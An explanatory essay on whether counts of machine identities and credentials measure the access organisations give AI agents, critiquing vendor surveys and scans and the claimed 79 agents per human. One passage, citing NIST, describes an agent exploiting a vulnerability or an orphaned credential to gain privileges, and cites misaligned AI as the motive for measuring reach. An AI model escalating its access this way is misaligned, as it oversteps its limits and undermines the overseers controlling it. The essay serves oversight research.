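# Machine identity and credential counts as a measure of the access given to AI

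## What are machine identities, and why might their number say something about AI?

A machine identity is an account or identifier that software uses to prove what it is. Organisations create machine identities so that programs can read databases, call one another and move files without human involvement. The security industry more often calls them "non-human identities". Security companies have published counts for years, usually as a machine-to-human ratio, which is the number of machine identities divided by the number of human identities in the same organisation or sample. Many published ratios are in the tens or hundreds to one, but a March 2025 headline on Digit.fyi gave 40,000 to one. Many of these companies now attribute the growth in machine identities to AI agents, which are software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

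If they are right, the count could serve as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for how much AI agents can reach inside the organisations that run them, which is hard to measure. Whether it is a good proxy depends on exactly what is counted. A single request from an ordinary program illustrates most of what is involved.

### One request, two programs

Suppose a company's program copies its customer database to an archive at two o'clock every night. The program starts, reads a long random string from a configuration file, and sends that string to the archive service with a request to store a file. The string is a credential, which is a secret or signed object that an identity uses to prove itself, such as a key, token, certificate or password. The archive service looks up the string and finds that it belongs to an account called backup-svc. The service has now recognised an identity, which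 engineers call authentication.

Next the service checks the list of what backup-svc may do. Each entry is a permission, a recorded right to perform an operation on a resource. If the list includes writing to the archive, the service stores the file. Otherwise, it refuses. This check is called authorization. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping authorization separate from authentication, because a program can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. Finally, the service records "backup-svc, write, 02:00" in its log.

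Now suppose the company retires the script and asks an AI agent to look after the backups. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. It is a draft for internet standards by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other firms. The agent software sends the instruction, with descriptions of the available tools, to a language model. The model's output selects a tool, and the agent software calls it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. According to the draft, the model should never receive the credential. The agent software presents it, much as any application would.

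So if the company gives the agent the old key, the archive service receives the same string, finds the same account, checks the same permissions and writes the same line in its log. The number of machine identities stays at one.

The service has no good way of noticing, either. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a fixed key does not prove who is calling, because any person or program that gets hold of it can use it. Stronger credentials help somewhat. A platform can issue a short-lived certificate to one running process, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that even this credential confirms which container a program runs in, not what the program will do next. An organisation can give its agents their own labelled identities, but how best to do so was still an open question in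 February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry what information an agent's identity should carry and whether it should last longer than a single task.

The swap did make unused permissions matter more. Say backup-svc also had permission to delete old archives, which the script never did. With the script, that permission would stay unused unless somebody stole the key or rewrote the code. An agent picks its operations while it runs, so it might delete archives if the model outputs a call to do so. Surapani and colleagues draw the same contrast between a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, and an agent that turns goals into calls.

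### Identities, credentials and things in between

An industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, in *Defining Non-Human Identity* (2026), offers a usable test. Something counts as a machine identity only if it can authenticate and can receive permissions, directly or indirectly. A script that never logs in to anything fails the test even if it does useful work all day. A key fails too, because the key is only the means by which some identity proves itself. Applied to the terms that turn up most often in published counts, the test gives this:

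| Term | What it is | Identity or credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | A machine identity that someone creates for a program to use inside a system. It often lasts for years. | Identity |
| Workload identity | An identity that a cloud or container platform assigns automatically to a running piece of software, sometimes for a few minutes. | Identity |
| API key | A fixed secret string that a program sends when it calls another program's interface (its API). It works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. | Credential |
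| Token | A digital pass, often signed and short-lived, that can carry statements about its holder and what the holder may do. | Credential |
| Certificate | A signed document that ties an identity to a cryptographic key. | Credential |
| OAuth grant | A user's or administrator's approval for an application to act on an account within stated limits. The application then receives tokens. | Neither: a recorded approval |

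The OAuth grant is hard to place in any such scheme. Otsuka and colleagues list "delegated" identity as one of four kinds of machine identity, but acknowledge that it is not really parallel to the other three, since any of them can carry a grant. OAuth grants still matter a good deal for AI because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents connect to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents, as Booth and colleagues explain.

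In practice, people mix up identities and credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance complains that credentials are "often mislabeled" as identities, but its own plan for a first inventory lists API keys alongside service accounts. The page *What are non-human identities?* from Okta, which sells identity software, gives keys, tokens and certificates as "types" of machine identity. TechTarget's *CISO's guide* (2026) puts machine identities at 10 to 50 times the number of human accounts, and its examples of machine identities are service accounts, API keys and workload identities.

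Counting identities and credentials together can inflate the total. A single program may use a token to reach a cloud provider and a certificate to communicate with other programs, which makes one identity and two credentials. Suppose a company has 100 employees and 1,000 service accounts, each with three keys. Its machine-to-human ratio is 10 if it counts accounts, 30 if it counts keys and 40 if it counts both, although its software has the same access in each case. Shared accounts have the opposite effect. When several applications log in with one database account, the inventory has a single entry for all of them, and nobody can tell from the logs which application did what.

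An agent is distinct from the identity it uses and the credential it presents. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the relation between agents and identities as many-to-many, because one agent may use several identities and several agents may share one. Working out the number of agents from the number of identities therefore requires knowing how a given company assigns identities to agents.

### Four quantities

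The backup account can also show why "access" is too loose a word for what a worried reader wants to know.

*Identities that exist* is the headline figure, and backup-svc adds exactly one to it.

*Permissions recorded* are the entries in the system's lists. Suppose backup-svc has three: it may read the customer database, write to the archive, and take on the role of restore operator. A role is a bundle of permissions that an identity can take on when needed.

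*Effective access* is everything a holder can do with its permissions, directly or through other systems. The restore operator can overwrite the live customer database, so backup-svc can too, although overwriting is not on its own list of permissions. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's main risk areas is that a service takes on another role and gains broader access than anyone intended, which reviewers underestimate when they look only at the service's own entries.

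*Access actually used* is the access recorded in the logs, which for the old script was one read and one write a night. It can differ from the permitted access for years. One of the Alliance's examples is a token that allows writing but that its owner uses only for reading, without anyone noticing.

For an identity *i*, let *R(i)* be the operations listed in its recorded permissions, *E(i)* the operations in its effective access, and *U(i)* the operations it has used. *E(i)* contains all of *U(i)*, and all of *R(i)* except entries that some other rule blocks. A count of identities doesn't measure the size of *E(i)*, so a company with ten narrow identities scores higher than one with a single identity that can do everything.

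For AI, the relevant measure is the combined effective access of all the identities that agents can use. This is at least as large as the *E(i)* of those identities pooled together, and it can be larger because permissions combine. For example, Surapani and colleagues list a leak that needs only a permitted way to read private data and a tool that can transmit it. If those two permissions belong to separate identities, each identity looks harmless in the inventory, but an agent that can use both can send the customer list to a stranger.

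Replacing a credential may not fix problems with the account that uses it. *Non-Human Identity Security Starts With This Simple Question* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes a security team that finds an exposed API key, replaces it and closes the ticket. The account behind the key may still have broad access to live systems, no known owner, and a purpose that ended two years earlier.

### The case for counting anyway

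None of this makes the count useless, and the argument for it is better than the definitional mess suggests.

An AI agent has to present some form of credential to use a protected system. Whatever its model or abilities, it goes through the same access checks as a backup script, and those checks leave records. If agents have their own identities, the number of those identities should follow the number of agents fairly closely. Standards work is heading in that direction. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues would require each agent to have exactly one primary identifier. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft during 2026. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and reports that many vendors are building registries for them.

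Organisations also already keep inventories, or are supposed to. The Cloud Security Alliance links the discovery of machine identities to inventory requirements in the payment card industry's security standard, the international standard ISO 27001 and the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial firms. Those requirements mostly cover assets and system components, so the link is partly the Alliance's interpretation. Still, a regulator could collect this number from a thousand companies far sooner than one that required new instruments. The industry was also publishing ratios before companies deployed agents widely, which provides a baseline that few other measures of AI deployment have.

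Two further points support using the count as a measure of AI access. The Cloud Security Alliance says that agents tend to receive broad permissions because whoever sets them up cannot predict what a task will need. Where that holds, an additional agent identity usually means substantial additional access, which makes the count more informative. NIST also warns that an agent, even one with strict limits, may exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential and use it to gain privileges. An agent could therefore end up using a forgotten key in an old configuration file, even if no one meant an agent to have it. On that view, even the total across all software is relevant to AI, though it indicates only how many keys there are to find, not whether any agent is in a position to find them.

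A measure of the access given to AI would be particularly useful to people worried about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. How much harm a misaligned agent does depends on what it tries to do and what it can reach. It is very hard to establish in advance what an agent will try to do, but an organisation can in principle record the accounts, permissions and network connections that determine its reach before anything goes wrong. A steep rise in measured access from one quarter to the next would be a warning that did not depend on catching a model misbehaving, and there would still be time to remove some of the access.

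### What a good proxy has to do

For the count to play that part it would have to meet three conditions.

A good proxy for AI access must rise and fall with that access. If a company lets an agent that reads customer orders issue refunds as well, the proxy should go up, and if the company later withdraws that permission, the proxy should come down. Identity counts may not fall in such cases, because the Cloud Security Alliance finds that agents' identities can outlive the tasks they served.

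A measure of the access given to AI must not change when that access stays the same. Suppose a company splits one large application into fifty small services and gives each an identity. The count goes up by fifty, but no AI agent has gained any access. Such changes are common. The Alliance names cloud computing, containers, small services like these and automation as the main drivers of growth in machine identities. Most of that is ordinary automation, software that follows fixed instructions with no AI model choosing its actions.

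Whoever produces the figure must also measure it the same way over time. A company that adds API keys to its definition between one annual report and the next will report growth that didn't happen. Workload identities are harder to count consistently because a platform can create and destroy thousands of them within minutes, so a snapshot at noon and a running total for the day can differ widely for the same system.

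Some failures of these conditions are more serious than others. An analyst who knows how much growth comes from ordinary automation can subtract it, and one who has the old definition can use it to recount. But if agents can gain access while the count stays flat, as happened when the backup agent inherited the script's key, correcting the count will not reveal that access.

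## How are the published ratios produced, and why do they differ so much?

Most published machine-to-human ratios come from a few companies that sell identity security software. Some of these companies survey managers. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives 82 machine identities for every human, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109, and ManageEngine's survey (2026) gives ratios "commonly exceeding 100:1". Other companies count what their products find inside customers' systems. Entro Labs' *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025), where NHI stands for non-human identity, gives 144 to 1. Veza (2025) gives 17 to 1, and Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which covers only cloud platforms, gives 10 to 1.

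| Publisher and date | Machine identities per human | Method | Population | What the publisher lists as machine identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk, April 2025 | 82 | Survey of 2,600 security decision makers | Organisations with 500 or more employees, 20 countries | No list in the announcement |
| Palo Alto Networks, May 2026 | 109 | Survey of 2,930 security decision makers | Organisations with revenue from $10.1 million upwards, the same 20 countries | Service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities, AI agents |
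| ManageEngine, January 2026 | "Commonly" over 100, near 500 in some sectors | Survey of 515 identity and security professionals | Organisations with revenue over $100 million, US and Canada | Service accounts, bots, certificates, agents, language models |
| Entro Labs, July 2025 | 144 (92 a year earlier) | Scan of over 27 million machine identities | Entro's customers | Service accounts, API keys, application tokens |
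| Veza, December 2025 | 17 (also 17 in May 2024) | Scan of "millions of identities" | Large companies that use Veza | Workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools, certificates |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 10 (about 5 in 2021) | Scan, over 500 risk assessments | Accounts on three cloud platforms | Virtual machines, apps, services, containers, scripts |

The highest ratio from scans is 14 times the lowest. Definitions explain some of the gap, since most publishers' lists of what they count mix identities with credentials, which inflates the total. But Veza's ratio is about an eighth of Entro's, even though its list is at least as broad. The rest of the gap must come from how the publishers collect their numbers, whose systems they examine, and what they count as a "human".

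### What a survey answer is

The CyberArk and Palo Alto figures come from a yearly study by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. The firm's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) describes the method as interviews with IT security decision makers. Managers answer questions about their organisations and the publisher averages the answers, without anyone inspecting the systems.

A survey respondent would need a full inventory of accounts, keys and certificates across every cloud platform and application to answer a question about machine identities accurately. Few organisations have one. CyberArk's 2025 announcement, which has the 82 to 1 ratio in its headline, describes machine identities as "mostly unknown and uncontrolled within organizations". If that is right, most respondents had no inventory to consult. In Palo Alto Networks' survey a year later, 84% of respondents believed that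 their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of what its service accounts and connectors can access.

So the survey answers are estimates. An earlier edition, CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022), put the ratio at 45 to 1 and reported that the average staff member has more than 30 digital identities. According to a footnote, CyberArk got the second figure by asking respondents to estimate how many applications and accounts each person uses.

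Most of the people giving the estimates were senior. Of the 2,930 people in the 2026 sample, 34.7% were top executives and 51.1% were senior managers. About 415 people ranked below senior management, including some 40 senior individual staff (1.4% of the sample). About 60% of the sample worked in general IT departments and 32% in IT security. Executives and senior managers approve security budgets, so it makes sense to ask them about spending plans, but they are a poor source for the number of tokens a build server holds.

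There is evidence that seniority affects the answers. Palo Alto Networks found that 54% of top executives thought their organisation completely effective at continuously limiting each identity to the access it needs. 61% of practitioners disagreed, so at most 39% can have agreed, a gap of at least 15 points. ManageEngine found a wider gap, with 80% of top leaders believing that their organisation tracks dormant or ownerless machine accounts and barely half of practitioners confirming it. Neither question was about the ratio, but a leader who is wrong about whether anyone tracks these accounts is unlikely to be right about how many there are. It is hard to guess whether such a leader's estimate would be too high or too low, because forgotten accounts would lower it and a half-remembered headline could push it either way.

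The survey's forecasts allow a rough test of how well respondents know these totals. In 2023 and 2024 CyberArk asked how much they expected the total number of identities, human and machine together, to grow over the next 12 months. Its *2023 Identity Security threat landscape report* (2023) gives the answer as 240%. Growth of 240% would literally mean 3.4 times the old total, but the *Identity Security Threat Landscape Report 2024* (2024) gives an average of 2.4 times and describes it as the same pattern as in 2023, so the earlier figure probably also meant 2.4 times. If both forecasts had come true, organisations would have had about 5.8 times (2.4 × 2.4) as many identities in 2025 as in 2023.

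The published ratio, meanwhile, rose from 45 machine identities per human identity in 2022 to 82 in 2025. Including the human identity, the total rose from 46 to 83, a factor of 1.8. This fits the forecast 5.8-fold growth in total identities only if the number of *human* identities more than tripled (5.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 3.2), even assuming no growth between 2022 and 2023. Forecasts fail for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the ratio is wrong, but it does suggest that respondents don't reliably know the totals needed to calculate one.

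The ratio also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose nine companies each have 10,000 employees and 20 machine identities per employee, and a tenth, a software firm, has 100 employees and 1,000 machine identities per employee. The average of the ten ratios is 118, but dividing all the machine identities by all the employees gives 21, and the median company has 20. Palo Alto calls its figure of 109 an average and doesn't publish the spread, so a few extreme answers might account for much of the figure.

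According to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*, nearly half of the organisations in ManageEngine's survey reported ratios above 100 to 1, so the median reported ratio was 100 to 1 or lower. The 500 to 1 in "some sectors" deserves even less weight, because each sector figure comes from only 40 to 50 people. ManageEngine's *Identity Security Outlook 2026* (2026) splits its 515 respondents almost evenly over twelve sectors, with 8% to 10% in each, so arts and culture has nearly as many as technology.

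### Did the survey ratio rise from 82 to 109?

A survey with a steady bias could still be useful for trends. If managers miss half of their machine identities every year, their counts will be too low but will still give the correct growth rate. Vanson Bourne says it designed the series to keep "a comparable scope and sample" so that CyberArk could track selected findings over time.

The 2025 and 2026 samples are partly comparable. Both cover the same 20 countries, and the mix of job titles seems stable, since top executives and senior managers also made up 86% of the 2024 sample. But the 2025 CyberArk survey was limited to organisations with 500 or more employees. Palo Alto describes its 2026 sample by revenue instead, and the lowest of its three bands runs from $10.1 million to $350 million. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, a firm at the bottom of that band has about 50 staff, and a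 firm with 500 staff has revenue of $100 million. Unless the researchers also set a minimum headcount, the 2026 sample includes companies that the 2025 rules would have excluded.

Small companies could easily move the average. A 50-person software firm may run as many cloud services as a manufacturer with 2,000 staff, which would give it a much higher ratio. Other small firms run almost no services of their own and would pull the average down. Without the ratios for each size band, we can't tell which effect was larger. The list of what counts may also have grown. Palo Alto's list includes service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and workload identities "and now AI agents", and the company attributes 79 of the 109 to agents.

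Respondents may also have seen the ratios from earlier editions, since CyberArk and its resellers advertise them to the managers whom Vanson Bourne interviews. A manager who has no inventory to consult but has seen "82 to 1" on a conference slide could base an estimate on that figure. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would tend to make the published ratio climb smoothly whatever happens in the systems themselves. The 33% rise in one year may be real, but the survey is weak evidence for it because the sample changed and the answers were estimates.

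### What a scan records

Scans count actual records, so nobody has to guess the total. The customer connects the vendor's product to its systems, the product reads the lists of accounts and keys in those systems, and the vendor adds up the results across customers. The total covers only the vendor's customers, and only the systems they have connected.

Entro's customers are not a random sample of companies, because Entro sells a product for securing machine identities and a company with few of them has little reason to buy it. Entro Labs' *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) acknowledges that its data "may reflect the security concerns specific to Entro's customer base". Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, infers that matters are worse elsewhere, because Entro's customers already pay attention to the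 problem. That is a fair argument about careless permissions, but the selection probably makes Entro's ratio too high for companies in general.

The set of connected systems matters just as much. If a customer connects a second cloud platform, its count jumps even though nobody created a new identity or credential. Products also look in different places. Entro's searches for secrets in code, vaults (stores for passwords and keys), build logs and chat tools. Veza's maps who can do what across directories, cloud platforms and databases, and its customers buy it largely to govern employees' access. A product that searches for keys will find more of them than one that maps permissions. It may also count the same key several times, since Entro Labs reports that organisations use at least five vault products and keep duplicate secrets in several locations. It isn't clear from Entro's reports whether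 it removes duplicates before computing the ratio.

Microsoft's ratio of 10 to 1 comes from a narrow scan. It covers Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms, and counts the software that runs there but not keys or certificates. The denominator is narrow too, because it leaves out employees who never log in to a cloud platform. If Microsoft had divided the same machine identities by the whole workforce, the ratio would have been even lower.

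### Who counts as a human?

Readers tend to assume that the ratio's denominator is people, and the publishers encourage them. CyberArk's 2025 announcement reports 82 machine identities "for every human", while Vanson Bourne, describing the same result, compares them with "human identities". If each employee has 30 digital identities, as CyberArk's respondents estimated in 2022, then 45 machine identities per *human identity* would be 1,350 per *person*.

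Palo Alto's forecasts show that the distinction is live. Its respondents expected human identities to grow by 56% over the next 12 months. No ordinary workforce grows like that, so at least for this question they must have been thinking of accounts. The same respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77%. Taken together, the two forecasts imply a ratio next year of 109 × 1.77 ÷ 1.56, or about 124, which is a rise of 13%. A reader who saw only the 77% would expect 193. (Averages of growth rates across companies don't combine exactly, so 124 is a rough figure.)

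Veza has described the denominator of its ratio in three ways: as "human workers" in 2024, as "human users" in its December 2025 announcement, and as human identities in *The State of Identity & Access Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* gives some of Veza's absolute counts, which are enough to work out which description fits.

- Veza singles out 2,188 machine identities for their power over cloud resources and puts them at about 0.01% of the total. That gives roughly 22 million machine identities. Because 0.01% is a rounded figure, the true total could be anywhere from 15 to 44 million.
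- It found 3.8 million dormant accounts, 38% of all users in the directories through which staff log in. That gives 10 million such users.
- It found 78,000 former employees with working credentials, 3% of all users. That gives about 2.6 million, evidently a different and smaller group of "users".

Dividing 22 million by the 10 million directory users gives a ratio of about 2 to 1, or at most 4.4 to 1 after allowing for rounding. Dividing by the group of 2.6 million gives about 8 to 1, and rounding could bring that to 17 to 1. So if all these figures describe one dataset, Veza's 17 to 1 can't be a ratio of machine identities to human accounts in those directories. It probably compares machine identities with employees. Veza also says it "normalized" its findings across customers but doesn't explain how, so the published ratio may include an adjustment that these totals don't reflect. Even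 so, the same scan could have supported a headline ratio of either 2 to 1 or 17 to 1.

### Two trends that don't hold up

Entro and Veza have each published a ratio more than once, but neither company's trend is reliable, even though a trend should be better evidence than a single number.

Entro Labs reports that the ratio rose from 92 to 144 (56%) between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Cabra reports that machine identities grew 44% over the same year. If machines grew by a factor of 1.44 and the ratio by a factor of 1.565, the number of humans must have fallen by 8% (1.44 ÷ 1.565 = 0.92).

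At 144 to 1, 27 million machine identities means about 188,000 humans. Working backwards gives about 18.8 million machine identities and 204,000 humans the year before. The fall in humans is odd, because a growing vendor would normally gain some from every new customer. The most likely explanation is that the mix of customers changed, with new ones that have fewer people and more software, though Entro's customers may all have cut staff or cleared out old user accounts. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* describes the 144 as an average of customers' separate ratios. If that is right, the two growth rates needn't be consistent, and a few software-heavy customers could have moved the average alone. On any of these readings, part of the 56% doesn't come from companies creating more machine identities. The base may also be small, since 188,000 people is about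 the workforce of one very large company.

Veza, by contrast, reported the same ratio, 17 to 1, in May 2024 and December 2025, a period in which Entro's ratio rose by half. Two other figures are also identical in both Veza reports: inactive users hold 16.5% of permissions, and 13% of users lack multi-factor authentication, the second check at login. One rounded number might easily repeat by chance, but three are less likely to, especially when one has a decimal place. The unchanged ratio is therefore doubtful evidence against the view that AI agents are multiplying machine identities.

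The later report includes new data. The share of dormant users rose from 14.7% to 38%, and Veza's category of ungoverned permissions rose from 5% of the total in 2024 to 28% in 2025. But Veza may also have carried some earlier results forward. If the ratio of 17 was one of them, both reports give the same measurement, and the unchanged figure is not evidence for or against growth.

### One survey, several citations

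By the time these ratios reach a general reader, they look better supported than they are. Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Idira launches as Palo Alto Networks extends CyberArk tech* (2026), and took over its survey. The 82-to-1 and 109-to-1 ratios therefore come from two editions of one study, by the same research firm. In *Non-human identities are outnumbering humans. Can your controls keep up?*, Jarmolowicz (2026) cites Palo Alto for 109 to 1, "up from 82-to-1 just a year earlier", and then cites CyberArk's research for more than 80 to 1, which is the same 82-to-1 result. Jarmolowicz, whose company distributes security software, says the precise number varies by methodology but the trajectory is unmistakable, although both ratios were produced with the same methodology.

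Other versions of the same result also circulate. TechRadar's *Identity breaches are on the rise, and are only getting worse* rounds the 2026 figure to 100 to 1 and credits "Palo Alto Networks' CyberArk". The older edition is now available as Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), dated May 12, 2026, so a hurried writer could cite two Palo Alto reports from the same month with different ratios. CyberArk's *Identity Security*, a vendor's paper that repeats the 45 to 1 ratio from 2022, is on NIST's website among comments from the public, and a reader who goes by the web address could mistake it for a NIST finding.

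Published ratios can lose their qualifiers in small steps as they are repeated. Nearly half of ManageEngine's respondents reported a ratio of more than 100 to 1. ManageEngine's own announcement described this as "commonly exceeding 100:1", under a headline about enterprises managing 100 times more machine than human identities. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, then gave 100 to 1 as the ratio at most organisations. Biometric Update's *Investment in identity security on the rise* stated that North American enterprises manage "at least 100 times more", which contradicts the original result.

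The numbers also don't always support attributing a ratio to AI. CyberArk's *AI Surge Drives a 40-1 Ratio of Machine-to-Human Identities* (2025), published in February with an interview from a 2024 conference, applies the 40 to 1 ratio only to "some organizations". The headline attributes this ratio to a surge in AI, but CyberArk had already reported a higher *average*, 45 to 1, in April 2022. Two months after the February article, the company announced a ratio of 82 to 1.

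All of these publishers sell a remedy for the problem they measure. Palo Alto used the 109 to 1 ratio at the launch of Idira, its identity security product, and the survey report closes with a page on what Idira can do. ManageEngine's announcement ends by describing its own product for controlling privileged accounts. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers false, and it doesn't always push the ratio up. Veza sells in the same market but publishes one of the lowest ratios, and its headlines are about permissions, which its product analyses. Commercial interest probably affects which quantity a company counts, and whether it explains the denominator, more than it affects the counting itself.

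### What survives the checks

All of these methods find more machine identities than human ones, usually at least ten times as many. The scans are the strongest evidence for this because they start from existing records, and Microsoft found a ratio of 10 to 1 without counting any keys or certificates. The size of the ratio is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, so a company with a ratio of 30 to 1 can't tell from the published figures whether that is high or low.

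The older numbers give a baseline from before AI agents. CyberArk's 45 to 1 appeared in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft's ratio, based on a count of virtual machines, containers and scripts, doubled between 2021 and 2023. Whatever the exact values, the ratios were already large and growing fast when only ordinary automation used these identities. A publisher who attributes the growth since then to agents has to show that they added to the existing growth, which requires counting them separately.

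## How much of the count is AI agents?

Palo Alto Networks' 2026 survey reports 109 machine identities per human, 79 of them AI agents. If that is right, agents make up 72% of the count, and the machine-to-human ratio already mainly measures AI.

The figure of 79 appears in one sentence, with no explanation of how respondents arrived at it. Palo Alto Networks' web page advertising the survey includes the figure of 109 and the 85% growth in agents that respondents expect in a year, but omits the 79.

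### Can there be 79 agents per person?

At 79 agents per human, a firm of 5,000 people would have 395,000 agents. Subtracting those 79 from the total of 109 machine identities per human leaves 30 for all service accounts, tokens, certificates and workload identities combined, or 150,000 at the same firm. The 30 is at least as hard to believe as the 395,000. The same survey series reported 82 machine identities of all kinds per human in 2025 and 45 in 2022, so if the 30 is right, ordinary machine identities per human have fallen by a third since 2022. Yet 41% of the 2026 respondents named additional cloud applications as a reason to expect more identities.

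The total rose by only 27 per human between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Even if all 27 were agents, the other 52 must have already been agents in early 2025 or have replaced other identities. Agents were still scarce in early 2025. Microsoft's customers built just over a million custom agents in one quarter, up 130% from the previous quarter, according to March (2025), in *Microsoft Hits 1MN+ Custom AI Agent Milestone*. At 52 per person, a million agents would cover about 19,000 people.

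Microsoft is not the only supplier, but its count of one million agents is generous because it includes agents that customers built, whether or not anyone used them. It also combines agents from SharePoint and Copilot Studio, and Copilot Studio lets anyone create an agent by describing it in ordinary language. More than 230,000 organisations had started using Copilot Studio by then, so the count averages about four agents per organisation.

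The number of ordinary machine identities per human would also fall if the number of human identities rose. But human identities would have had to multiply by 2.7 in a year to bring the ratio from 82 to 30 without anyone deleting ordinary machine identities.

Relabelling is a more likely explanation. A manager who thought of something as a bot or a service account in 2025 may have called it an AI agent in 2026, sometimes with good reason. Palo Alto Networks describes companies connecting AI "brains" to service accounts they have relied on for years, which adds an agent without adding an identity.

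The figure is consistent with respondents' growth forecasts, which counts in its favour. They expected agents to grow by 85% and machine identities as a whole by 77%. If agents are 79 of the 109, the other 30 would have to grow by about 56% for both forecasts to be right, and that is an ordinary growth rate in this survey. This assumes that respondents included agents in "machine identities" when they gave the 77% forecast, and their answers are still guesses.

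### What might respondents have counted?

Palo Alto doesn't publish the question it asked about agents or a rule for counting them. It describes agents as software that can reason, act and call tools, but its examples include tools that summarise meetings, and it sorts agents in the survey into autonomous, conversational and generative ones. A chatbot that answers questions about holiday leave would fit the conversational group, and a program that drafts emails would fit the generative one. Many such programs don't choose and carry out actions, so they aren't agents in the sense used here.

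The counting rule matters even more than the definition. Suppose a firm buys one AI assistant for its 5,000 employees. A manager could reasonably count it as one agent, because it is one product, or as 5,000, because the firm has 5,000 licences. Someone who looks at the logs might count each session instead, so an employee who starts eight conversations a day would add 80 agents to the count in two working weeks.

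Respondents also estimated that only 40% of their AI agents have access to organisational data, such as customer records or financial systems. That leaves 47 of the 79 agents per human without any. Those agents seem more likely to be chat sessions or writing aids than workers with accounts of their own. TechRadar reports that in the UK results, 34% of agents had access to financial records and high-value systems. So even if the figure of 79 is right, it overstates the number of agents per human with access to anything important.

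### Other counts of agents

Other surveys have asked managers how many agents their organisations use, and the answers are far lower. A Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT leaders found an average of 12 per *organisation*. Salesforce's research partner was Vanson Bourne, according to Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce*. Vanson Bourne also ran Palo Alto's survey.

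The two results can't be counts of the same thing. Even if every employee used all 12 agents as assistants, and a respondent counted a separate copy for each employee, the result would be only 12 per human. To reach 79 that way, a firm would need 79 different assistants that every employee used. Sessions, or something similarly short-lived, fit the number better than products or licences do.

Jitterbit (2026), which sells integration software, found an average of 28 agents among organisations that had begun using AI. A December 2025 survey for Gravitee, which sells API management software, gave a mean of 36.9. According to longform.social, Gravitee multiplied this by the roughly 85,000 businesses in the US and UK with at least 250 employees and announced that corporations had over three million agents. Six months later the estimate was 7.2 million, according to CIO Influence, or about 84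 per business if Gravitee used the same method. Part of that rise may be due to a change in respondents, since the first survey included IT practitioners and the second polled chief technology officers and vice-presidents of engineering.

These figures are also managers' estimates, so they have the same weaknesses as the machine-to-human surveys, and they surely miss agents that employees set up on their own. But the gap is very large. At 79 agents per person, even a business with 250 employees, the smallest in Gravitee's population, would have 19,750 agents.

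Security companies that look inside customers' systems haven't reported anything on that scale either. *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, found 467% more agents than a year earlier. The company also chose to publicise its finding that some organisations run more than 1,000 agents.

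Microsoft has the largest direct count. Its Agent 365 product keeps a registry of a company's agents, including those built on other companies' models. On a call in July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that the registry had nearly 40 million agents from tens of thousands of companies. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so the average is at most 2,000 agents per company. Microsoft also said on the call that EY had rolled out a software suite that includes Agent 365 to 400,000 employees, and that KPMG was extending Microsoft's Copilot assistant across a workforce of 276,000. At 79 agents per employee, those two firms would have 53 million agents, more than the entire registry.

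Microsoft's own offices are a better test, since few companies have more reason to use agents. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported more than 500,000 agents across the company, or about 2.2 for each of its roughly 225,000 employees. The agents produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, an average of one response per agent every eight days. A few popular agents probably produced most of the responses while many went unused, although some may do useful work that doesn't involve responding to anyone.

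The same announcement cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that 1.3 billion agents will be in circulation by 2028. At 79 agents per person, fewer than 17 million people would account for that total, and the world has far more office workers than that.

### How counts of agents inflate

The Agent 365 registry can grow faster than companies create agents. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) reports that it had over 50 million entries by October 2026, up more than 30% in a quarter. Microsoft had already announced "tens of millions" in March, when the product was in preview and only two months old. Customers can't have built all of those in two months, so much of the early growth must have come from finding agents that already existed. Later growth also includes agents from every new customer that signs up.

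The number of entries also doesn't reflect changes in how much agents are used. Microsoft's auditing product had recorded 7.6 billion agent activities by October, five times the total a quarter earlier, while the registry grew by about a third over the same quarter. Some of the difference may come from customers turning on auditing.

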